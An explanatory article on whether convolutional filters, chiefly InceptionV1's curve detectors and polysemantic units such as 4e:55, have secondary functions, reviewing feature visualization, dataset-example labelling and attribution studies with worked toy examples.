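# Secondary functions of convolutional filters

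## What a convolutional filter computes and what counts as a secondary response

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, common in image recognition, that passes an image through a stack of layers, each made up of filters. A filter is a set of learned weights that the network applies at every position of the image, producing a map of how strongly the filter responds at each one. Researchers usually name a filter after its dominant pattern, the visual pattern that produces its highest output, such as a curve detector, fur detector or dog-head detector. Many filters also have a secondary response, which is a weak response to something else. It counts as a secondary function only if later layers use it.

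A filter's weak response may be a fainter version of the detection it is named for, a second function, or a by-product, unused by later layers, of how the network stores information. Each interpretation leads to a different label for the filter, and the images that activate it most strongly often don't help determine which interpretation is correct.

Researchers have studied what single filters respond to for about as long as convolutional networks have worked well in practice. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the modern work to Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2014 visualized the filters of the image classifier AlexNet and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns deeper in. From 2017, researchers continued this work in the online journal Distill. It grew into a programme called Circuits, in which they tried to explain a network filter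 by filter and connection by connection. Much of the detailed research on secondary responses comes from that programme and from a single network, InceptionV1.

### From pixels to an activation

A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. These grids are the first channels. Every filter takes in all the channels of the previous layer, but only inside a small window. It multiplies each number in the window by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant, the bias:

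z(x, y) = bias + Σ w(i, j, k) · h(x + i, y + j, k)

Here h is the output of the previous layer, k runs over its channels, and i and j run over the positions in the window. The sum z is the filter's pre-activation. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces negative values with zero to give the activation, max(0, z). The network repeats this at each window position with the same weights, so the filter produces a grid of activations, which is one of the input channels for the next layer.

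Activity in the earlier channel excites the filter if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. The bias works as a threshold. With a bias of −0.5, the filter outputs zero unless the weighted inputs sum to more than 0.5. The bias alone can therefore determine whether a weak pattern produces a small activation or none.

The terminology is inconsistent. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) calls a filter at one position a neuron and the filter across all positions a channel. Much other work, including later work by some of the same people, calls the entire filter a neuron or a unit.

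### InceptionV1

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced this network as GoogLeNet. The network set a new state of the art in that year's ImageNet challenge, in which a model sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. It takes 224 by 224 pixel images, has 22 layers with weights, and applies a ReLU after every convolution.

The network begins with three ordinary convolutional layers, conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2. Nine Inception modules follow, from mixed3a to mixed5b. Researchers often drop the prefix, so 3b means mixed3b and 4e:55 means filter 55 in mixed4e.

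A module runs four branches on the same input and stacks their outputs. The first branch has 1×1 filters, which combine channels at a single position. The second has 3×3 filters, and the third has 5×5 filters. The fourth takes the maximum over each 3×3 neighbourhood and then applies 1×1 filters. In mixed3b, these branches supply 128, 192, 96 and 64 filters respectively, for a total of 480.

To save computation, the 3×3 and 5×5 branches first pass their input through a bottleneck, a narrow layer of 1×1 filters. In the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, 32 bottleneck filters connect the 256 channels of mixed3a to the branch's 96 filters. Individual bottleneck filters are hard to interpret because they carry so much compressed information. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, therefore multiply the bottleneck's weights by those of the branch's filters and study the direct connection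 to the wider layer before the bottleneck. For one 5×5 filter in mixed3b, this connection has 5 × 5 × 256 = 6,400 weights. The result is approximate because it ignores the ReLU in between.

The part of the image that can affect one activation is the filter's receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives its width for a chain of L layers:

r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁

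In this formula kₗ is the width of the window in layer l, and s is a layer's stride, the number of positions the window moves at each step. The 7-pixel window of conv2d0 gives a receptive field of 7. A pooling layer with a window of 3 follows, and because conv2d0 has a stride of 2, pooling adds (3 − 1) × 2 = 4 pixels. A 1×1 layer adds nothing. By conv2d2 the width is 19. Where the network branches, the widest path sets the figure, which here is always the path through the 5×5 filters. The formula and the layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list together give these values:

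| Layer | Filters | Output grid | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 112×112 | 7 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 56×56 | 11 |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 56×56 | 19 |
| mixed3a | 256 | 28×28 | 59 |
| mixed3b | 480 | 28×28 | 91 |
| mixed4a | 512 | 14×14 | 171 |
| mixed4b to mixed4e | 512 to 832 | 14×14 | wider than the image |
| mixed5a, mixed5b | 832, 1,024 | 7×7 | wider than the image |

A patch 91 pixels wide can contain several patterns, but the filter reduces it to one number. So a weak activation in mixed3b could come from a faint curve across the patch or from something unrelated in a corner.

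### Finding out what a filter responds to

The simplest way to study what a filter responds to is to run many real images through the network and sort them by how strongly they activate the filter. The images selected this way, called dataset examples, come from the whole range of activations, high and low. But a photograph contains many things, so a filter may seem to respond to an object that only tends to appear alongside the real cause.

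Feature visualization avoids that problem by building an image from random noise. The procedure computes how a small change in each pixel would change the filter's output, adjusts the pixels to raise that output, and repeats. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) treat the result as causal evidence, since everything in the finished image is there because it made the filter fire more. Without further constraints, though, the procedure yields high-frequency noise that excites the filter but resembles no natural image. Researchers suppress the noise by penalizing high frequencies, by jittering and rotating the image between steps, or by steering the optimization towards realistic pictures. With the strongest of these constraints, it becomes unclear which parts of the image come from the filter and which from the constraint.

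The more serious limitation is that optimization normally produces only one extreme example. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe a filter, 4a:143, whose optimized image showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. They then optimized several images together, adding a diversity term that penalized images for resembling one another. For each image, they multiplied the responses of every pair of channels in the layer, summed over positions, and put the results in a table. The penalty grew with the cosine similarity between the tables of different images. Some of the resulting images for 4a:143 had no eyes, and one had upward curves. The filter was apparently responding to fur texture, which was broadly confirmed by dataset examples, including a spoon similar in colour and texture to dog fur.

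The diversity term can introduce unrelated details because it pushes the images to differ, but it also revealed stranger filters, such as 4e:55, whose images showed cats, foxes and cars.

### Weak activations and polysemantic filters

A filter such as 4e:55 is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated patterns. Olah and colleagues add that a pure filter, which responds to only one kind of pattern, can still respond to varied images. For example, a dog-head detector that fires for heads facing left and heads facing right is pure because both are dog heads. Olah and colleagues found no shared feature among the patterns 4e:55 responds to, which are the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars.

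In common usage, a polysemantic filter responds about equally strongly to several different patterns. A filter can also respond most strongly to one pattern and have a secondary response, which is a weaker response to a second class of stimulus. With or without a secondary response, activation fades as the input becomes less like the main pattern. If there is no secondary response, weak activations come only from messy versions of that pattern. The same images would activate both kinds of filter most strongly.

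Olah and colleagues leave the second possibility open even for curve detectors, which are among the best-understood filters in InceptionV1. They argue that curves cause these filters to fire and that any other stimulus that does so must be rare or produce weaker activations, which allows for a weak secondary response.

### A toy filter with two patterns

A small example makes the possibilities concrete. Let a be the strength of pattern A in the filter's window and b the strength of pattern B, each on a scale from 0 (absent) to 4 (clear and complete). The filter computes

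z = 1.0a + 0.3b − 0.5

and then applies the ReLU. A is the dominant pattern. The table gives the activation for several images, with the original bias and with a bias of −1.5.

| Image | a | b | Activation, bias −0.5 | Activation, bias −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 4 | 0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| B alone | 0 | 4 | 0.7 | 0 |
| A and B | 4 | 4 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Faint A | 1.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Faint A with B | 1.2 | 4 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

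With the original bias, an image of B and an image of faint A both give an activation of 0.7, so the activation alone is not enough to tell which pattern was present. Attribution can separate them. An input's attribution is its weight times its strength, which is the amount it contributes to the pre-activation before the bias is added. The total is 1.2 for both images, but it comes entirely from B in the first and entirely from A in the second.

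With the bias at −1.5, B can no longer fire the filter on its own, because it contributes at most 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, less than the 1.5 needed. But B still lowers the strength A must exceed to fire the filter, from 1.5 when B is absent to 0.3 when B is at full strength.

Unlike in this example, a pattern reaches a real filter through many weights. Forty weights of 0.03, each on an input of 1, together contribute 1.2, as much as B does at full strength. Voss and colleagues generally inspect the largest weights into a filter, because going through the long tail of small ones is impractical. They acknowledge that they do not know how much of a filter's behavior the small weights explain, so a pattern like B could easily be among them.

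### What maximizing the activation shows

Feature visualization follows the derivatives of a filter's output, which for the toy filter are 1.0 with respect to a and 0.3 with respect to b. Because both are positive, if one image has room for both patterns, the procedure will raise a and b to 4, where the output is 4.7. The finished image will show A decorated with B.

The bias is a constant, so it drops out of the derivatives. The optimized image is therefore the same whether the bias is −0.5, where B alone can fire the filter, or −1.5, where it cannot. This ambiguity also arises with curve detectors. Olah and colleagues note that small lines perpendicular to the curve slightly increase these filters' activation, but an optimized image that shows both does not establish what the lines would do without the curve.

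Now suppose that A and B cannot share an image, because both need the centre of the window, say, or because one needs a dark area where the other needs a bright one. A simple way to express the conflict is to require that a + b be no more than 4. At that limit b = 4 − a, and the pre-activation becomes

z = 1.0a + 0.3(4 − a) − 0.5 = 0.7a + 0.7

An image of pure B scores 0.7 and an image of pure A scores 3.5. Every step from B towards A raises the score, so the procedure ends at pure A. The resulting image contains no B, although B alone activates the filter with the original bias.

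A diversity term could bring B back only if its reward for difference outweighed a loss of 2.8 in activation. For a filter with weights of 1.0 and 0.9, the same exchange would reduce activation by 0.4. This may be why the diversity term works well on filters like 4e:55, which have several strong patterns, and there is little reason to expect it to work as well with weak ones.

The highest-ranking dataset examples also leave out B, because images of A fill the top of the list. To find images of B, a researcher has to sample from a chosen range of small activation values, called a low activation band. In the toy filter, B alone reaches about 15 per cent of the maximum activation.

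### Four sources of a weak activation

The toy filter's weak activations can have four different sources, and one real filter may have several of them at once.

A faint or imperfect version of the dominant pattern, A, activates the filter weakly, which is called a graded response. Which responses count as graded depends on how the dominant pattern is described. The spoon that activated 4a:143 is an unrelated stimulus if the filter detects dog heads, but an imperfect example of the dominant pattern if the filter responds to a fur-like texture. Some apparent secondary responses will therefore turn out to be graded responses once the filter has a more accurate label.

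When the bias is −1.5, B is a modifier, meaning that it raises the response when A is present but cannot activate the filter alone. A weak activation can then come from a trace of A that would have stayed below the threshold without B, as in the last row of the table. The filter still has one subject, A, and an accurate label would mention B as something that strengthens the response.

With the original bias, B is an alternative cause because it can activate the filter when A is absent. This case most resembles a secondary function, but the response counts as one only if a later layer uses the 0.7.

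Interference can produce the same 0.7. Networks can store more features than they have filters by spreading each feature over several filters, which is called superposition, and the overlap causes unwanted activations. The weight of 0.3 on B may be a side effect of superposition, and later layers may discard the response it produces. Suppose a later filter detects A by applying a weight of 1 and a bias of −1 to the toy filter's output. Full-strength A gives 3.5 − 1 = 2.5, while B alone gives 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, which the ReLU turns into zero.

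A filter can therefore have the same weights, bias and activations on every image whether its secondary response is an alternative cause or interference. To tell which it is, a researcher has to examine the weights that later layers apply to the filter's output, or remove the weak activations and measure what changes.

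## The case that a filter has one function and its weak responses grade away from it

The simplest view is that a filter has one function and all its weak activations are graded responses. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) argue for this view in *Curve Detectors*, a Circuits article about ten filters in mixed3b of InceptionV1. Each filter fires most strongly for curves in one orientation and less as the curve turns away from that orientation.

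Curves were a practical choice. Researchers disagreed about whether filters track anything a person could name, but most accepted edges as real features, and curves are only slightly more complex than edges. Curves are also easy to draw, and the mixed3b layer is close enough to the pixels for researchers to trace its connections back to the input.

The article makes four claims about the filters: that curves cause them to fire, that they respond to many kinds of curve, that they are pure, and that as a family they cover all orientations. The purity claim is the relevant one here. Cammarata and colleagues state that curve detectors are not polysemantic and have "no meaningful secondary function". Edges and angles do activate the filters weakly, but the authors see this as a natural extension of how the network detects curves. They also make the weaker claim that any secondary function would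 have to be rare.

Cammarata and colleagues used feature visualization as part of their evidence. Every image they optimized for a curve detector contained curves, even with a diversity term, so the filters are unlikely to respond to a second pattern about as strongly as to curves. Feature visualization gives little evidence about patterns that activate a filter more weakly, as the toy filter illustrated, so they also looked at real images across the whole range of activations.

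### Sorting the images that activate 3b:379

Some of this work had to be done by hand, so they focused on one filter, 3b:379, and expected the main ideas to carry over to the other nine. It fires in about 11 per cent of cases across the ImageNet photographs. Its average pre-activation is about −200, well below the threshold of zero.

When the filter does fire, it usually fires weakly. Its positive activations follow an exponential distribution, so each equal step up in activation divides the frequency by the same factor. If m is the average positive activation, the share of positive activations above a value a is

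share above a = e^(−a/m)

About 63 per cent of the activations then fall below the average, and only 0.7 per cent exceed five times the average. If a filter fires in 11 per cent of cases, those strong activations occur in about 0.07 per cent of all cases. The images used to label the filter a "curve detector" are therefore a tiny fraction of those that fire it.

Cammarata and colleagues sampled images at random from different parts of the range, including negative values. The images changed in a regular way:

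| Pre-activation | What the images tended to show |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves that resemble the filter's optimized image |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves, which were too flat, off the preferred orientation or defective in some other way |
| Near zero | Straight lines, images without arcs, and some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

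We would expect this order from graded responses. If a second pattern could fire the filter weakly, it would have appeared in the weakly positive range, but the sample there mostly showed damaged versions of the first pattern. The negative end also supports the label, because the images that inhibit the filter most are curves in the wrong orientation.

A person who already believes that a filter detects curves may see curves in an ambiguous photograph. Cammarata therefore sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each band of activation, with bands 100 units wide, so that the common weak activations did not swamp the rare strong ones. He used four labels:

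- Curve, for a curve that crosses most of the image in an orientation similar to that of the filter's optimized image.
- Imperfect curve, for a similar curve with at least one significant defect, such as a flat arc, an angle that interrupts it or a slightly wrong orientation.
- Unrelated, for an image without a curve.
- Opposing curve, for a curve more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

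The labels separated cleanly by activation, and the filter's strong responses were highly selective for curves. But many images that activated the filter were labeled neither as curves nor as imperfect curves. If 3b:379 has a secondary response, it should appear in those images.

To find out why images fired 3b:379, the researchers calculated the absolute value of each mixed3a filter's attribution, then optimized an image to excite the mixed3a filters in those proportions. The result is a grey, partly transparent drawing of whatever in the photograph influenced 3b:379. The drawings indicated that the filter was responding to curves rather than to clocks, which appear in many of its strongest dataset examples.

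For many of the "unrelated" images, the drawing showed a subtle curve that Cammarata had missed. He had found such curves hard to judge because, after hundreds of images, he began to see afterimages and could not always tell a faint curve from an illusion. The authors concluded that the filter had outperformed the labeller on these images, so the apparent secondary responses were graded responses to a curve. They do not say how many of the images this explains. They attribute the remaining cases to labelling errors or to noisy images that make the filter misfire.

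After Cammarata and his colleagues adjusted for how common each activation is in ImageNet, most of the images he had labelled as curves also came from the range where the filter fires weakly or not at all. They attribute this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves, so they did not calculate what share of all curves the filter detects. When they weighted each activation by its size as well as its frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the filter's average output.

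### Drawn curves, edges and angles

Photographs lack measurements of the curves in them, and clean curves are rare. Cammarata and colleagues addressed the first problem by rotating photographs that activated a curve detector. The response rose and fell in a bell shape around the preferred orientation, and as one filter stopped firing, the next one started. They then drew their own curves, a method borrowed from research on biological vision, and varied the radius and orientation.

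Simple drawings raised the activation of 3b:379 to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The most effective drawings had about the same orientation and curvature as the filter's optimized image. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

The filter was selective about orientation but accepted a wide range of radii. At the extreme, it responded partially to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations. Some geometry explains why an edge can count as an imperfect curve. Across a window of width w, an arc of radius R turns through an angle of 2·arcsin(w/2R) and departs from a straight line by at most R − √(R² − w²/4). Olah and colleagues put the radius to which the curve detectors respond at around 60 pixels. For a window 60 pixels wide, the formulas give:

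| Radius (pixels) | Turn across the window | Greatest distance from a straight line (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60° | 8.0 |
| 120 | 29° | 3.8 |
| 240 | 14° | 1.9 |
| Infinite (a straight edge) | 0° | 0 |

A curve with a radius of 240 pixels is almost straight across this window. A filter that responds to flat curves will therefore tend to respond to straight edges too, unless other inputs suppress the response. Tight curves activated 3b:379 over a wider range of rotations than flat ones because a tight curve contains many orientations, so one part of it may still match after the whole shape has turned.

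The filter might still respond to any shape with a line in the right orientation. Cammarata and colleagues could not draw every possible shape, so they tested angles. The filter fired when either arm of the angle lined up with the tangent of its preferred curve, and most strongly when both did, which is when an angle looks most like that curve. They also drew a series of shapes that gradually changed from angles into curves. The highest activation rose at every step, so roundness adds to the response beyond what a correctly oriented line produces alone.

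One computation can produce all these responses, as a small model shows. Suppose a filter detects an arc made of five pieces, with tangents at −30, −15, 0, 15 and 30 degrees. If we ignore exact positions, the filter adds 1 for each piece where the image has a contour within 20 degrees of that piece's tangent, then adds a bias of −1.5.

| Image | Pieces matched | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred curve | 5 | 3.5 |
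| Curve with twice the radius | 5 | 3.5 |
| Angle with arms at −22.5° and 22.5° | 4 | 2.5 |
| Straight edge at 0° | 3 | 1.5 |
| Angle with arms at −22.5° and 67.5° | 2 | 0.5 |
| Straight edge at 45° | 1 | 0 |

The five-piece model has no weights specifically for detecting edges or angles. Edges and angles activate the filter because they contain some pieces of a curve, but they activate it less than a full curve does because other pieces are missing. In the previous section's toy filter, by contrast, pattern B had its own weight and could activate the filter without containing any part of A. If 3b:379 works like the five-piece model, its responses to edges and angles count as graded responses. Confirming that it does requires examining its weights, although Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, did hand-build curve filters that approximated the real ones across a range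 of radii and orientations.

The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. The response generally weakens as curves differ more from the preferred one, but not smoothly, so a clean curve can occasionally produce a weak activation.

### Later work on the same filters

Researchers still use these tests. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, repeated the drawn-curve experiment on the original filters and on features from a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a larger learned set. The filters again responded to curves around their preferred orientations, and some of the autoencoder's features filled gaps between those orientations. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies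 a similar test to vision transformers, recording a feature's highest activation for each angle of a drawn curve.

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026) offers a reason why the responses should be graded. The group trained a model that describes a layer's activations with small blocks of directions instead of single directions. One block stayed active for curves in every orientation, and its contribution traced a continuous closed loop as a drawn curve rotated. The group concludes that the curve detectors all read from this one representation. If so, neighbouring filters respond to some of the same curves because each reads the same continuous quantity, orientation, in a different way.

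The loop is also more complex than a circle. Fel and colleagues split it into components that repeat once, twice or three times per full turn, which account for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of its variance. A filter that reads mainly from the component that repeats twice cannot distinguish a curve from the same curve turned by 180 degrees. This fits an earlier observation that some families of curve filters respond alike to both. A second peak in a filter's response may therefore come from how the layer encodes orientation rather than from a separate detection. However, Fel and colleagues rotated only curves, so their experiment does not test whether anything else can activate these filters.

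### A secondary response that disappeared with a better label

Filter 4a:406, in the next layer, mixed4a, at first looks like a counterexample. It appears to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other angles. Someone who had seen only its responses to drawn curves could reasonably list those angles as a secondary response.

In dataset examples, the filter responded to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, and Cammarata and colleagues concluded that it is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. A tilted circle appears in a photograph as an ellipse, which bends sharply at its two ends and gently along its near and far sides. A filter for ellipses could plausibly respond to separate curves at several angles, since each resembles part of the outline. The odd responses would then be weaker versions of its response to the rim of a cup.

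Like the spoon that activated 4a:143, this example strengthens the case for a single function because it shows that an apparent second function can come from a poor description of the first. But if researchers may redefine the dominant pattern whenever an unexpected response appears, they can make almost any collection of responses fit one label. A new label should therefore predict responses other than those that prompted it. For 4a:406, drawings of ellipses at different tilts should activate the filter more strongly than any of the separate curves. Cammarata and colleagues rely on dataset examples here and acknowledge that choosing between an abstract shape and a real object is partly a matter of judgement in this layer.

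### How far the evidence reaches

The evidence is strongest for 3b:379 when it fires strongly. Optimized images, photographs and drawings all indicate that it detects curves, and these methods have different weaknesses. The drawings also give good reason to treat edges and angles as partial curves. The evidence is weaker for faint activations, where a secondary response would be most likely to occur, and for filters that nobody has studied in the same detail.

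The result for 3b:379 shows that a filter can have graded weak responses, but it gives little indication of how common such filters are. Cammarata and colleagues picked curve detectors partly because they are easy to test, and labelled images for only one of the ten. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* acknowledges that many other filters in these layers received only a few minutes of inspection. Filters deeper in a network may also behave differently. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) found significantly higher polysemanticity scores for neurons in the fourth layer group of a network than in the third. Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, report that the inputs behind a neuron's lower activations are often very different from those behind its highest ones.

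The labelling has limits even for 3b:379. One person did all of it, so it is unknown how often another observer would have disagreed. Hiding the activations kept him from matching his labels to the filter's output, but it could not help him recognize faint curves. The categories were also all defined by curves, so any second pattern would have been labelled "unrelated", along with every other image that had no curve. The labels alone could not show whether the images in that category had something in common.

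A sample of this size can also miss a pattern that matters. If 50 images from the range below the average positive activation contained no example of a second pattern, that pattern could still account for about 6 per cent of the range, at the 95 per cent confidence level. For a filter that fires in 11 per cent of cases, with the exponential distribution described above, that would be about 0.4 per cent of all cases. The filter would then respond to the second pattern more than five times as often as it produces activations above five times the average. Because the responses to the second pattern are weak, they would add less than half as much to the filter's total output as those strong activations do. Whether such a response counts as rare therefore depends on the comparison used.

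Attribution is the main evidence that "unrelated" images contain curves, but it is not fully independent of that conclusion. The drawings show what excites the filters in mixed3a, and researchers had already identified many of the filters that feed 3b:379 as detectors of lines and early curves. If a patch of fur or foliage happened to excite several of them, the drawing would show pieces of line and curve even if a person would see no curve in the photograph. The drawings also use absolute values, so inputs that inhibited 3b:379 appear alongside inputs that excited it. Because the drawings are grey, they would be poor at revealing a contribution from colour.

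The method could still have produced evidence against the authors' claim. If one group of unrelated images had fired 3b:379 through texture filters, the drawings should have shown texture. A drawing can also help someone find a faint contour, which they can then confirm in the photograph. But the study lacks a comparison with "unrelated" images that did not fire the filter. If attribution drawings revealed subtle curves just as often in those images, the curves would not explain why the others fired it. A second labeller could make that comparison without knowing which group each image came from.

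The drawn curves avoid the problem of labelling, since the researchers know exactly what each image contains, but they test only the shapes someone thought to draw. *Causal scrubbing*, which describes a method for testing explanations of networks, narrowly summarizes the curve experiments as explaining why a filter's activation correlates with how close a curve's orientation is to a reference angle. An explanation can account for that correlation and still leave out a response to something that is not a curve.

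In *Zoom In*, which introduced the Circuits series in March 2020, Olah and colleagues make the case for curve detectors more cautiously. Of their seven arguments, four use optimized images, dataset examples, drawn curves and rotated photographs, and three use the weights that build the filters or carry their output to later layers. They write that these arguments together do not fully exclude "some rare secondary case" in which a curve detector fires for a different kind of stimulus.

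They are also consistent with a common but weak secondary response. *Curve Detectors* goes further, claiming from the labelled images and their attribution drawings that a secondary function would have to be rare. For the faint activations of 3b:379, the claim therefore depends on how many of the "unrelated" images really contain curves.

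## The case that one filter carries several patterns

Even if curve detectors have only one function, other filters in the same network respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to both cats and cars. Olah and colleagues found nothing in common between them, so a better label is unlikely to explain all of 4e:55's responses, although one did for 4a:406.

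Filters that carry several patterns make a network much harder to explain. A weight between two filters that each carry one pattern has a simple meaning, such as "wheels are evidence for a car". If each filter carries five patterns, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

### How diverse images exposed 4e:55

*Feature Visualization* revealed the mixture with its diversity term. For a set of images, the procedure maximizes

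total activation − λ · Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b)

The sum runs over pairs of images, Gₐ is the table of channel products for image a, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for similarity between images. If λ is zero, every image can converge on the same pattern. With a larger λ, a second cat adds a large penalty. A car avoids most of that penalty and also strongly activates 4e:55, so the set included both animals and cars.

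The diversity term can also introduce unrelated details, so the optimized images of cars alone would be weak evidence. The article therefore shows them beside dataset examples, which the term cannot affect.

### Several views of one object

Filter 9 in mixed5a responds to several kinds of ball, but it is pure in the same sense as the dog-head detector from the first section. Olah and colleagues traced how the network builds such dog-head detectors. Over three layers, it has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which inhibit each other. Both pathways then excite a later filter. The regions that excite this filter extend in different directions for the two orientations, so the snout ends up at the same point in either case. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases".

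The dog-head detector and 4e:55 both combine separate inputs, but only 4e:55 is polysemantic. When the dog-head detector fires, there is probably a dog's head at that position, whichever way it faces. 4e:55 fires for both cats and cars, so a later filter needs activity from other filters to distinguish them.

The two kinds of filter should also respond differently to intermediate images. Olah and colleagues suggest using a 3D model to draw dog heads from many angles. An invariant detector should keep firing as the head turns from left to right. A cat's face and a car have no such natural series of images between them.

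### Early searches for several patterns per filter

Researchers had noticed before 2017 that the images that activate a filter most strongly might not show everything it responds to. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) describes a filter in a network's fifth convolutional layer that responded to flowers, although none of the nine images that activated it most contained any. Images optimized to activate the filter showed the flowers only partially.

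Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, looked for such patterns systematically in a variant of AlexNet. For each hidden filter, they took the 1,000 images or image patches that activated it most, out of 50,000 images. They then:

1. recorded the activations of the filter's whole layer for each image, and compressed these into a point on a two-dimensional map;
2. divided the points into ten clusters;
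3. averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster;
4. started feature visualization from each average instead of from random noise.

In the first two layers, the images for each filter did not vary noticeably. From the third layer, they differed in rotation, pose and colour, and in higher layers they showed different numbers and types of object. Most of this variety looks like invariance. For example, the output for "bell pepper" produced images of red, yellow and green peppers.

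Some filters near the end of the network were harder to classify. One combined a turtle with a scuba diver, and its top images also included whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues suggested the label "something underwater". They could not determine whether the filter detected a general concept or a mixture, and two further visualization methods did not settle the question.

The number of clusters was a choice, so finding ten does not mean that a filter has ten patterns. The method is also unlikely to find weak responses, because it discards 98 per cent of the images at the start. Even a good starting image may not help, since the optimization sometimes began from a photocopier or a truck and ended at the same yellow dog. The toy filter from the first section would behave similarly if A and B could not share an image.

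In *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2018) included weak activations. They started by noting that one filter may fire at both the head and the neck of a horse, producing several peaks in its grid of activations. Their method assigns each activation to one of several part patterns or to a noise category.

The method assigns activations to patterns mainly by position. A peak that marks a real part of an animal should keep a stable distance from patterns in the layer above, while a peak caused by the background should move around. The method links each pattern to 15 patterns in the layer above and models their relative positions with a normal distribution. It then alternates between assigning activations and updating the positions for 20 rounds. It uses weak activations too, but gives strong ones more weight.

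Zhang and colleagues applied this to several networks that they had adapted to images of animals. To test the patterns, they measured how much the distance from a pattern to an animal's head, back and tail varied between images, as a fraction of the image's diagonal. The average variation was 0.064 for the patterns and 0.140 for whole filters in VGG-16, and 0.085 and 0.133 in ResNet-50.

The patterns therefore track particular places on an animal better than whole filters do. But the researchers again set the number of patterns in advance, at 40 per filter in the lower two of the four VGG-16 layers they studied and 20 in the upper two. A model with 20 components will divide almost any filter's activity into smaller regions. The head and neck of a horse also belong to one object, so a filter that fires at both may have a single function, such as detecting a certain texture or outline. The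 test used the 20 images that best fitted each pattern, so it gives little information about the faintest activations.

### How many filters a concept needs

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi asked how many filters it takes to represent one concept. They used more than 60,000 images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For 682 of the concepts, the labels also marked which pixels showed the concept.

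Their baseline was the best single filter for each concept. They kept the highest 0.5 per cent of a filter's activations and measured how well those positions overlapped with the marked pixels. Then they trained a weighted combination of all the layer's filters for the same task. To find out how many filters mattered, they retrained the combination with only the highest-weighted filters, varying how many they kept.

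When filters in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet were combined to mark the pixels belonging to a concept, performance peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Deciding whether a concept appeared anywhere in an image took about 50 filters for most types of concept, but only about 15 for scenes. The combination did at least as well as the best single filter for 76 per cent of concepts on the first task and 88 per cent on the second. Many of the remaining concepts had too few training images.

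If an object needs 16 filters, each of those filters probably contributes to other objects too. Fong and Vedaldi found that about 15 per cent of the filters in the first layer were each the best filter for marking the pixels of at least 20 concepts. Some sharing was unavoidable because the layer has 64 filters for 682 concepts, an average of 10.7 concepts per filter. A filter can also serve several concepts without being polysemantic. Filter 66 in the last convolutional layer helped to mark sheep, cows and horses, apparently by detecting the torso of a farm animal.

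The pixel-marking task used only activations above the 0.5 per cent cut-off, while the yes-or-no task averaged a filter's full output over the image. Weak activations could therefore contribute to the yes-or-no task, which may be one reason it benefited from more filters, although the tasks differ in other ways. In both tasks, the weights came from a new model that the researchers trained. The weights show that information about a concept is available across many filters, but not that the network's own later layers use it.

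### Tracing two patterns to different inputs

More recent work does show a network using one filter for two purposes. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) searched the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 for filters that mattered to at least two classes. A filter mattered to a class if it supplied more than 3 per cent of the layer's attribution to the class score in 75 per cent of that class's training images. An equal share among the layer's 2,048 filters would be about 0.05 per cent.

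Filter 1660 met this standard for both digital clocks and cauliflowers. Hesse and colleagues then averaged the attributions from the previous layer to the filter separately for each class. The two lists of averages had a cosine similarity of 0.47, where 1 would mean the same inputs in the same proportions. The researchers classed filters with a similarity below 0.5 as polysemantic, after checking that almost all pairs of classes below that value were far apart in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning.

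They then made two copies of each polysemantic filter and deleted from each copy the inputs that mattered mainly to the other class. Across all filters that met the criterion, the copies' activation on their own class averaged 114 and 125 per cent of the original. On the other class, it fell to −9 and −21 per cent. So these filters detect the two patterns largely through different weights, as the toy filter does with A and B.

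Unlike B, filter 1660 responds strongly to both of its patterns, and its top 16 images include both clocks and cauliflowers. Neither pattern is a secondary response in the usual sense, but the filter contributes substantially to both class scores, so it is good evidence that a single filter can have two functions.

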